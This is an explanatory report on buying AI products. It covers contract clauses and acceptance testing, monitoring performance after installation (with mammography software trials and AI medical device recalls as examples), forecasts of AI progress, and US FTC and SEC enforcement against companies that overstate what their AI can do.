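The European Union has model clauses that public buyers may copy into their contracts. The March 2025 version comes in a full form for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for others. The clauses follow the act's requirements and cover risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and audits. Their drafters left acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract. A city that adds the clauses to a vendor's standard terms may therefore gain the right to audit a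 product but not to refuse payment if it performs poorly.

British guidance on buying AI, first published in 2020, advises public bodies to plan for the whole life of a system, including testing and the risk of dependence on its supplier. The Procurement Act 2023, a general purchasing law that took effect in February 2025, goes further for large contracts. It requires most public buyers to set at least three performance indicators for a contract worth more than £5 million, assess the supplier against them at least once a year, and publish the result. A buyer can omit the indicators if it decides they would not suit the contract. It also chooses them itself, so it could pick response time, uptime and training sessions delivered, none of which measures accuracy.

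### Vendors' objections

Vendors reasonably object that these terms cost money and will raise the price. A vendor with a true 90% product that stands to lose $400,000 if it fails the 200-case test has a 4% chance of failing through bad luck, so it might ask for about $16,000 more. But a vendor with an 80% product would expect to lose about $396,000. The buyer can therefore learn something about quality from a vendor's willingness to accept the test, before anyone runs it. This helps with the problem Akerlof described, in which buyers who cannot recognize good products refuse to pay enough for them.

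That reasoning holds only if vendors know how accurate their products are and can afford to wait for payment. A small company may have an excellent product but too little cash to go six months without income. The buyer can pay such a company in smaller stages, or have a neutral third party hold the money until the product passes. For a $5,000 subscription, 100 hours of scoring would cost more than the software, so a short free trial with the right to cancel makes more sense.

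Vendors also fear blame for failures that the buyer caused. MD Anderson switched its records software, kept changing the project's goals and bypassed its own IT specialists, and no vendor alone could have made the product succeed. The contract can list what the buyer must supply, such as data in an agreed format and clinicians to answer questions, and extend the vendor's deadlines when the buyer is late. If the product passes its tests on data that staff have prepared by hand but fails on the live feed, the fault probably lies in the connection, and the parties can apply the contract's terms for repairing it.

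Trade secrets are a weaker objection to testing than to inspection, because a buyer can score a product's answers without seeing its code or the model's internal numbers. Vendors have a fairer objection to publication. A buyer may set a product up badly and then report the result as if it applied everywhere, which is roughly what Flock says happened in Roseville. The contract can give the vendor 30 days to read the findings and correct factual errors, and the right to have its reply published with them, without letting it veto publication.

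### Whether such clauses work

There is little direct evidence on whether performance terms in contracts improve the results of AI purchases. Getting it would require comparing similar purchases with and without these terms. Even that comparison could overstate their benefit, because buyers with careful contracts probably also choose and manage products more carefully. Calculations about acceptance tests show only how well a test can separate adequate products from inadequate ones when someone runs it properly.

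In the 1970s, Digital tested R1 on 50 real orders, and the results gave a fairly accurate picture of how the program would perform in the company's plants. This is modest support for basing a purchase contract on measured performance.

MD Anderson's experience suggests that enforcing contract terms matters more than how they are worded. The hospital already had rules on competitive bidding, board approval and IT oversight, and the project's leaders avoided or ignored many of them. Staff also paid invoices without always recording that someone had received and accepted the work. An acceptance clause would have given the hospital grounds to refuse payment, but the people approving the invoices would still have had to use it. They would have been more likely to use it if someone outside the project, with no stake in its success, had been required to sign off on the test result before any payment.

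## Measuring performance after installation and explaining a shortfall

A product can pass its acceptance test and still add nothing in daily use. To find out, a buyer has to keep measuring and compare work done with the product to the same work done without it. Radiologists in the United States used one kind of breast cancer screening software on millions of mammograms before researchers made that comparison on a large scale.

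### Two generations of mammography software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist then decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD in 1998, after promising studies on selected sets of mammograms. In 2001 radiologists used it on less than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

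A 2007 study of CAD in ordinary practice covered 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that time. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so chance could easily explain the rise. Comparing each facility with its own past removes lasting differences between facilities, but it can't rule out the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. Many of the radiologists were also still getting used to the software.

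Another study, published in 2015, allowed for this learning period. The researchers examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about four-fifths of them read with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. Radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it, perhaps because they looked less closely at areas the software had left unmarked. But the researchers did not assign CAD at random, so radiologists may have used it more on mammograms that were hard to read. NEJM Clinician summarizes another American study, of 1.6 million mammograms. After facilities introduced CAD, their sensitivity did not change and they called slightly more women back.

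Because cancer is rare and CAD put several marks on a typical mammogram, radiologists had to dismiss nearly 2,000 false marks for each one that pointed to a cancer. By 2015 Americans were spending more than $400 million a year on CAD.

An English trial had a better result. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), most of the 31,057 women had their mammograms read both by two radiologists and by one radiologist with CAD. The pairs found 199 of 227 cancers and called back 3.4% of women, while the single readers with CAD found 198 and called back 3.9%. CAD might have saved a radiologist's time, but with about five more callbacks per 1,000 women. No group had one reader without CAD, so the trial can't show how many cancers a single radiologist would have found without it.

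The second generation of software learned from large numbers of images and can score a whole examination. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of one such product. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and also marked suspicious areas. Because the groups were large and randomly assigned, differences between the women are very unlikely to explain the result.

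In the trial, radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That is a fall of 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, but they did not show that AI lowers it. A trial with an 80% chance of confirming a fall of this size would need roughly 590,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as this one had.

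The published rates also imply that AI-supported screening found about 340 cancers and standard screening about 260, while interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, numbered about 82 and 93. So AI-supported screening found about 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of this difference. Most of the other extra cancers would probably not have shown up before the next round. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. Comparing the number of cancers in each group at the next round would help distinguish these possibilities. Reassuringly, the gain held for invasive cancers and did not depend on in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

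| Study | Comparison | Random assignment | Sensitivity with software | Sensitivity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1998–2002 | Seven facilities before and after CAD | No | 84.0% | 80.4% |
| US, 2003–2009 | Mammograms read with and without CAD | No | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| England | One reader with CAD, or two readers | Yes | 87.2% | 87.7% |
| Sweden | AI sorting and marking, or two readers | Yes | 80.5% | 73.8% |

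Sensitivities are comparable only within a row. The Swedish researchers, for example, followed women for up to two years instead of one, which gave missed cancers more time to appear.

The Swedish result applies to one product used in one way. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the product as version 1.7.0 of ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara. A clinic where one radiologist reads every mammogram would need its own comparison. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of better software from the benefit of using it in a new role, since both changed together.

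### Monitoring in routine use

Few buyers can run a trial with 106,000 people, but most can monitor a product in four ways.

Error reports cost little and can start on the first day, but staff report only the mistakes they notice. A false alert annoys them immediately, but they may not notice a missed case for months.

A monthly audit fills this gap. Reviewers score a random sample of cases, including ones the product did not flag, before seeing its output. Suppose a product has an error rate of 5% and the buyer audits 100 cases a month. If the buyer investigates whenever an audit finds 11 or more errors, it will have a false alarm about once every seven years. If the true error rate doubles to 10%, each audit has a 42% chance of triggering an investigation, and the chance of at least one within three months is about 80%. A buyer that can't wait that long has to audit more cases.

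Changes in the patients or the data often show up sooner in simple daily counts, which need no expert judgment. A buyer can track the share of missing inputs, the average score and the number of alerts per 100 cases. If alerts drop by half the day after a laboratory changes its units, the cause is probably the connection to the laboratory.

A performance figure can fall even if the tool works exactly as before. Positive predictive value, for example, falls when the disease becomes rarer. A simple comparison of alerts with outcomes can also count a successful warning as false, because a nurse may have responded to it and prevented the patient from deteriorating. Reviewers should therefore check what staff did after an alert, as well as what happened to the patient.

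The buyer can keep a set of scored cases and use them to compare each new version from the vendor with the old one. Recording the version number with every output makes it easier to connect a later drop in performance to a particular update. The buyer should replace some of the cases every year, because old ones gradually stop resembling current work.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Regulators gather reports from many buyers, so they can notice problems that a single hospital would miss. American manufacturers must report harmful events and malfunctions to an FDA database, to which health workers can also report. European rules require manufacturers to issue safety notices when they correct a device. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched both kinds of record for 903 AI devices that the FDA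 had authorized by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after authorization. (A recall may be a correction and need not take the product off the market.)

For 22 of those 43 devices, the researchers found nothing in either source. They searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some records. Even so, hospitals can't take an absence of reports as a sign that a device works well.

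Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, known as 510(k). This route lets a company sell a device similar to an existing one without having to test it prospectively on people.

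Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in their raw figures, where companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. The link became much less certain after they adjusted for other differences. Devices with missing study information had a 39% higher risk of recall than devices with a study, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to more than three times as high. Hardware also complicates the comparison, since companies recalled 12% of products that combined software with equipment and 2% of those that were software alone.

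A hospital may learn little about its own patients even from a reported study. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a clinical study, but only two of the studies gave any information by age group and only one by sex.

Studies disagree about what causes recalls. Ren and colleagues conclude that problems with how people used a device most often triggered recalls. But their data show only that someone had reported such a problem for 12 of the recalled devices, and the recall may have had another cause. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, used the causes listed in FDA records for 162 recalls. Software design accounted for 68 and user error for two. However, these causes come mainly from the manufacturers'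 own investigations, 37 of which were unfinished. Chen and colleagues also say that software changes contributed substantially, but their table lists them as the cause of only seven recalls. The number of problems after updates may be higher, because companies can fix faulty software with another update without calling it a recall. Lee and colleagues had to exclude such fixes.

Recalls are a poor guide to whether a product is worth buying. A maker has no reason to recall a product that runs as described but improves nothing, as happened with CAD in the American studies.

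### Finding the cause of a shortfall

Performance in use depends on several steps, and a buyer can measure each one separately. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that should catch 80% of urgent cases, and finds after a year that it has led staff to act in only 24% of them. The logs show that staff ran the tool on half of the urgent cases, that it flagged 80% of those, and that staff acted on 60% of the flags:

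0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24

The tool is performing as promised. Replacing it with a perfect one would raise the result only to 30%, while running the current one on every case would raise it to 48%. The 48% figure assumes that the tool would do equally well on the cases staff now skip. If they skip the difficult ones, the gain would be smaller.

When the tool itself looks weak, the buyer can run it on recent local cases with carefully prepared inputs. The buyer can also ask the vendor or an independent tester to run the current version on the cases used to support the original claim. Together with the usage logs, the results indicate which of the four sources caused the gap.

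| Vendor's test cases | Buyer's cases, product alone | Daily use | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The capability never existed, or an update removed it |
| Good | Poor | Poor | The vendor's test was weak or selective, or the buyer's cases differ |
| Good | Good | Poor | The users differ from those in the test, or the live inputs do |
| Good | Good | Good, but rare | Few people use the product |

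The second row leaves two possibilities, which the buyer can tell apart by looking at the local cases that match the vendor's description of its test. If the product does badly even on those, the test was probably weak or selective. If it does badly only on the others, the buyer's cases differ from the vendor's.

A trial led by Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford found a large gap between how well chatbots performed alone and how well people performed when using them. The researchers gave about 1,300 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them which condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots named a relevant condition 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Participants using the chatbots did so less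 than 35% of the time, compared with about 47% for the control group. Chatbot users were no better than the control group at deciding what care to seek.

The transcripts show that many users left out important symptoms, so a relevant condition came up in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. Users then often failed to pick it out from the other conditions the chatbot had suggested. A vendor that quoted the 95% would be giving a true figure for a task its customers don't perform. The participants were imagining an illness, and people who are really sick might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too worried to.

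The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all date from 2024, and newer ones handle medical conversations much better. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of replies to 5,000 realistic health conversations, GPT-4o scored 32%. OpenAI's o3, released less than a year after the first version of GPT-4o, scored 60%, and current models are stronger still. But HealthBench grades replies to conversations written in advance, so it doesn't measure whether a live user will mention the right symptom or act on good advice. Someone would have to repeat Bean's trial with current models to find out how much of the gap remains.

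### The argument from slow adoption

Some researchers attribute AI's modest effect on the economy more to slow adoption than to weak products. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes the economy. Companies have to build it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to rearrange their work. The later stages can take decades even when the technology is good.

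Electric motors are the classic example. The economic historian Paul David found that they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. The motors worked, but a factory laid out around a central steam engine gained little from them until its owner redesigned the building and the flow of work. The short lives of many expert systems in Gill's survey also had more to do with management than with technical failure.

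Recent figures give some support to this view. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If that is roughly right, AI could have been very useful for those tasks without much effect on work as a whole. For example, if a tool halved the time spent on 5.7% of all work, it would save less than 3% of working time. Dubach, in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, cites consultants' surveys from 2025 in which a quarter of companies' chief information officers had launched an AI project and 40% expected nothing in full operation until 2026 or later. Those surveys are now old, and consulting firms sell help with adopting AI.

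But slow adoption can also mean the product is bad, and a vendor can always blame its customers for not using a product enough. Ontario's public servants mostly ignored the approved chatbot but used other AI websites heavily, so they were not reluctant to use AI. Fast adoption doesn't show that a product works, either. American radiologists took up CAD quickly once Medicare paid more for it.

A buyer can test whether slow adoption explains a shortfall by giving training, technical help and time to some randomly chosen departments before the others. If use rises in those departments and results improve with it, adoption was the obstacle, but if results don't improve, the problem is the product or the way it fits into the work. Comparing departments that chose to use the product heavily with those that didn't is less reliable, because the heavy users may already have been better managed.

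### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In the summer of 2025, newspapers around the world reported that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People who doubt vendors' claims often repeat the number, so it deserves the same scrutiny as a vendor's accuracy figure.

The report drew on a review of about 300 public AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organizations, and a survey of 153 business leaders at conferences. It found that 60% of organizations had looked into an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use. The 5% is a share of all the organizations, including those that never ran a pilot, so a quarter of those that ran one succeeded. The report's figures for general-purpose chatbots were far better, with 50% of organizations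 running a pilot and 40% going on to full use, or four out of five of those that ran a pilot.

The standard for success was demanding but vague. A task-specific tool counted as a success if users or executives said it had caused a marked or lasting gain in productivity or profit. A pilot that saved each employee ten minutes a day might well have failed this standard, and so might one still under way. The standard also relied on people's impressions, which METR's trial with software developers showed to be an unreliable measure of time saved.

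The sample was small too. If the 5% came mainly from the interviews, it represents two or three organizations. With three successes out of 52, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%, assuming a random sample, which this was not. The report also doesn't compare AI with other new software, and many ordinary software pilots are never adopted.

NANDA also had an interest in the conclusion. It develops technology for networks of AI agents, and the report recommends tools that remember and learn from their users, as such agents are supposed to do. This interest doesn't make the figure wrong, but a buyer would want to know about a similar interest behind a vendor's claims.

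The evidence supports only the narrower claim that, by mid-2025, few of the organizations NANDA contacted said a specialized AI tool had clearly raised their productivity or profit. It doesn't support the claim that 95% of pilots fail, and a company in late 2026 can't use it to predict how a pilot with current models is likely to turn out.

### Forecasts that were too low

People can also lose money by expecting too little of AI. Todd, who writes about how soon AI might match human abilities, compared forecasts from 2025 with what happened over the following 18 months. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

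| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
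| Share of work tasks that AI assists with | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

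Leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, though only slightly. Todd suggests that someone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well. That is impressive for a technology forecast, but an extra year's wait is a serious shortfall for a hospital that has signed a contract for a feature due in six months.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that described extremely fast progress up to the end of 2027, also overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 75%, a development the scenario places a year ahead would take 16 months. However, the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning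 $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Most of the forecasts Todd scored concern benchmarks and sales, so they are good evidence that people underestimated demonstrated capability but weaker evidence about deployed performance. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, which is some evidence that it works in use, though insurers also paid for CAD for many years.

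### How quickly an evaluation goes out of date

METR's time horizons give a buyer a rough idea of how long a test result stays current. The researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and have AI models attempt the same ones. They then fit a curve of the chance of success against the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, *h* is the time horizon, meaning the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research, and that their progress was getting harder to measure.

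A failed test can quickly become misleading at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. Suppose, for simplicity, that *k* is 1 and a buyer's task is four times as long as the best model's horizon. The model succeeds 20% of the time, and the buyer reasonably decides against it. If the trend continues and applies to the buyer's work, the best model will succeed half the time seven months later and 72% of the time after a year.

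Even specialists can underestimate how fast AI capabilities improve. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. In early March, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called this prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR has since added longer ones.

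The trend may not apply to a buyer whose work depends on judgment. METR's update also included hard-to-score tasks, and models did worse on some of them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but not necessarily at the same speed.

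Progress at the leading AI companies doesn't improve a product that is already installed. Many hospitals were still using Epic's original sepsis model three years after its replacement came out. A buyer who keeps a set of scored local cases can run both the installed version and the newest alternatives on it every few months, with little extra work once the scoring is done. Studies of patient outcomes take much longer. The last women joined the Swedish mammography trial in December 2022, and its results on interval cancers came out in January 2026, because the researchers had to wait for any missed cancers to appear.

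## Disclosure rules and their enforcement

A buyer who measures a product's performance and finds it worse than claimed can renegotiate or cancel, but the vendor can keep making the same claim to everyone else. Stopping the claim usually takes a regulator or a lawsuit. In the United States, both rely mainly on laws against deception that are much older than AI. Some newer rules require vendors to disclose how well their products perform, but governments have already delayed or proposed to drop some of these rules.

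### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising in most American industries. Under a policy statement from the FTC (1984), a company must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. Lawyers call this evidence substantiation. The FTC reasons that a company stating a fact about a product implies that it has grounds for the statement, and that customers would rely on the statement less if they knew it had none. A company that tests a claim only after advertising it has therefore broken the law, even if the test supports the claim.

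If an advertisement mentions evidence, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that evidence. If it doesn't, the FTC decides how much evidence the company needs by weighing six things: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of producing evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. Claims about a program that drafts hospital records need much stronger evidence than claims about one that recommends films.

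The FTC can charge a seller with making a false claim, which requires proof that the product doesn't do what the seller said, or an unsupported one, which requires only proof that the seller's evidence was inadequate. Neither charge requires proof that the seller meant to deceive anyone. The second is often far easier to prove for AI. Suppose a vendor advertises fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries, as Pieces Technologies did, and the true rate is one in 5,000. An investigator would have to check about 15,000 summaries for a 95% chance of finding even one severe error, but can request the vendor's test records by letter.

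Evidence that a company gathers after making a claim can still help the company. The FTC may consider this evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, whether the earlier evidence was good enough, and how broad an order should be. It often drops a matter if the claim turns out to be true.

Puffery, such as "the smartest assistant you'll ever meet," falls outside both charges. Under its policy on deception, the FTC (1983) generally does not pursue exaggerations that ordinary customers would not take seriously. "Cuts drafting time by 40%," by contrast, is a factual claim. Many AI slogans fall in between, and their meaning depends on what else the advertisement promises.

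### Four FTC cases

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". The slogan alone might have passed for puffery, but the company also made specific promises. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* lists advertisements for "ironclad" demand letters and for a tool that would check a business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address. A customer who wanted to sue for assault typed a short phrase about the incident and received a half-page letter containing that phrase, a sum of money and a warning. DoNotPay had not hired any lawyers to test its legal features, and its staff had not checked the quality of most of the documents. Its website also carried a quotation that appeared to come from the *Los Angeles Times* but was from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young contributors.

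In letters to public commenters on the DoNotPay case, the FTC called the company's claim to work like a human lawyer unsupported and its claim about checking websites false. The agency did not need to compare DoNotPay's letters with a lawyer's to call the first claim unsupported, because the company had never made that comparison.

Workado sold a program to detect AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the model came from an undergraduate thesis by students in Norway, who had trained it on abstracts of academic papers. The 98.3% came from the students' test on academic text, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. On a mixture of human and AI text that was not academic, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text. Workado had run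 no tests of its own, and the students' lower results were publicly available online.

The FTC also made a mistake when it announced the case. It gave 53% as the program's accuracy on general text, and an official said it "did no better than a coin toss". But the 53.2% is the program's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it detected. If that figure and the 74.5% came from the same test, and half of the texts were human, the specificity was about 96%, so the program would wrongly accuse about one in 24 human writers, compared with half for a coin toss. That difference matters a great deal to a student suspected of cheating, though the 98.3% claim is still unsupported.

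PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that the American media company Cox Media Group (CMG) launched an advertising service called "Active Listening" in 2023. CMG and two smaller firms told small businesses that AI would listen to conversations through people's smart devices and use what was said to target local advertisements. The FTC alleged in May 2026 that the service used no voice data and that the companies were buying email lists from data brokers and reselling them at a large markup. The companies also claimed that consumers had opted in by accepting terms of service when they installed apps. The FTC added that the service would have broken the law in a different way if it had worked as advertised.

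The orders became final in August, with a total payment of $930,000 (FTC, 2026). The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked for broader terms, including a ban on surveillance products. The FTC refused because nobody had listened in on anyone (FTC, 2026).

Air AI sold conversational software and licenses to resell its services. Air AI's advertising promised that the software could work autonomously and let buyers replace employees or avoid hiring them, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The FTC (2025) sued the company and its owners in an Arizona federal court, alleging false claims about business growth, earnings and refunds. The defendants settled in March 2026. The FTC announced an $18 million judgment but suspended all but $50,000 of it because they could not pay.

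| Company | Main claim | Problem with the evidence | Payment | Claim in use by | FTC action announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | AI works like a human lawyer | No lawyer had tested it | $193,000 | January 2022 | September 2024 |
| Workado | Detects AI text with 98.3% accuracy | The test covered only academic text | None | November 2022 | April 2025 |
| Air AI | Software replaces staff, and buyers earn substantial sums | The FTC called the earnings claims false | $50,000 | February 2023 | August 2025 |
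| CMG and partners | AI targets advertisements from overheard conversations | The service used no voice data | $930,000 | 2023 | May 2026 |

All four cases settled, so no court weighed the evidence at trial. The details are the FTC's allegations, though many concern the companies' own web pages and are easy to verify.

### Claims made to businesses

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts the CMG action as the FTC's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Troutman still gave the total as 13 in late August. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) counts "more than a dozen" in 2025 alone, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts. Another DLA Piper alert, *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), found only three between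 April 2025 and early February 2026.

The FTC applies the same standard of evidence whoever the customer is, although people often assume that business buyers can look after themselves. Because the agency isn't a party to the sales contract, it can act on a salesperson's promise even when a clause stops the buyer from relying on it. FTC action can also release buyers from their contracts. In 2024 the agency accused Evolv Technologies, a maker of AI weapons scanners, of exaggerating how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. The settlement let some school customers cancel.

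But few of the cases involve a hospital, bank or government department buying from a large vendor. Many concern schemes that promised people an income from a business run by AI. One company, Growth Cave, said its software would automate "nearly 100%" of the work of running an online course. Customers still had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and write the messages to potential clients. Cases like this are easier to win than a dispute over whether a hospital tool's AUC is 0.83 or 0.63. They also don't show how the FTC would treat a vendor whose evidence was real but weak.

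### Misleading investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursues companies that mislead investors about AI. In its first such cases, in March 2024, two investment advisers paid a total of $400,000. One of them, Delphia, had told clients that it used AI to analyze their personal data and choose investments, when it had no such capability. In January 2025 the SEC settled, without imposing a fine, with Presto Automation, which sold AI that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that the product removed the need for human order-takers, but people stepped in on the vast majority of orders.

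The most serious case concerns Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping company Nate, which allegedly used contract workers to do the job of its AI. In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the SEC accuses him of raising more than $42 million through false statements between 2019 and 2022. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also announced fraud charges against him in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. According to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), he pleaded not guilty that December and was free on a $250,000 bond.

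A criminal conviction would require proof beyond reasonable doubt that Saniger meant to deceive investors. Most overclaiming would not meet that standard, because the seller may sincerely believe the claim. Prosecution therefore mainly threatens people who know the capability doesn't exist. Investors also have different interests from buyers. A company can describe its technology honestly in its financial filings and still let salespeople exaggerate to customers.

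### Why the FTC set aside the Rytr order

Rytr, an AI writing service, had a feature that drafted customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving people the means to deceive others and banned it from offering any service that generates reviews. The case did not concern a capability claim, because nobody alleged that the feature worked worse than Rytr said.

In December 2025 the FTC canceled its order against Rytr. *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives mainly legal reasons. The original complaint did not identify a single published false review or allege that Rytr knew customers were using its drafts to deceive people, and an honest customer could use the feature to write a first draft. The commission also argued that, under its 2024 theory, the makers of pencils and word processors would be guilty too. It had a political reason as well, since the White House's AI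 Action Plan of July 2025 had told the FTC to review past orders and set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

The commission reversed the order more because its membership had changed than because of new facts. Andrew Ferguson, its chairman by then, had voted against the original order. Some Rytr users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, and the earlier majority saw little legitimate use for such a service. Still, the case was weakened by the lack of evidence that anyone had published a false review, and a permanent ban on a whole type of product is a severe remedy for harm that nobody has demonstrated.

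The decision did little to protect vendors that overclaim. The FTC said it would keep acting against companies that deceive people about what their AI can do, and the order cites DoNotPay as an example. Five months later, the agency applied the theory behind the Rytr case to CMG's two partners because they had supplied CMG with misleading sales material.

Critics also argue that demanding evidence can suppress truthful claims. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* cites cereal makers that advertised health benefits before the science was settled. The think tank considers the possible harm small and the public benefit enormous, because rivals began competing on nutrition. Similarly, a small AI company with an excellent product might be unable to afford a large trial, while a bigger rival can pay for one and advertise the result.

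The FTC's six factors for deciding how much evidence a claim needs include the cost of producing that evidence and the benefit of a true claim. The cost depends partly on what the company wants to claim, since a modest error rate takes far fewer checks to support than an extremely low one. A small vendor can also report exactly what it tested, for instance that two doctors found no serious errors in 300 discharge letters from one hospital, which is more useful to a buyer than a bigger claim without evidence.

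### Whether the penalties deter

Suppose an overclaim brings a vendor an extra profit *G*, and the chance that a regulator ever acts is *q*. A penalty *F* makes the overclaim unprofitable on average only if

*F* > *G* / *q*

If a claim brings in $1 million and the vendor faces a one-in-20 chance of a case, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to deter the vendor. An order to repay the $1 million would have an expected cost of only $50,000, so even a full refund would not deter a vendor that thinks it will probably escape.

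The payments the FTC obtains are often less than a full refund. DoNotPay charged $36 every two months, or $216 a year, for its general membership at the time covered by the complaint. Its $193,000 payment equals one year's fees from about 900 subscribers. The agency also made DoNotPay notify everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. If the company averaged more than about 300 subscribers over those three years, it collected more in fees than it paid. Air AI's $50,000 payment was less than 0.3% of the judgment against it.

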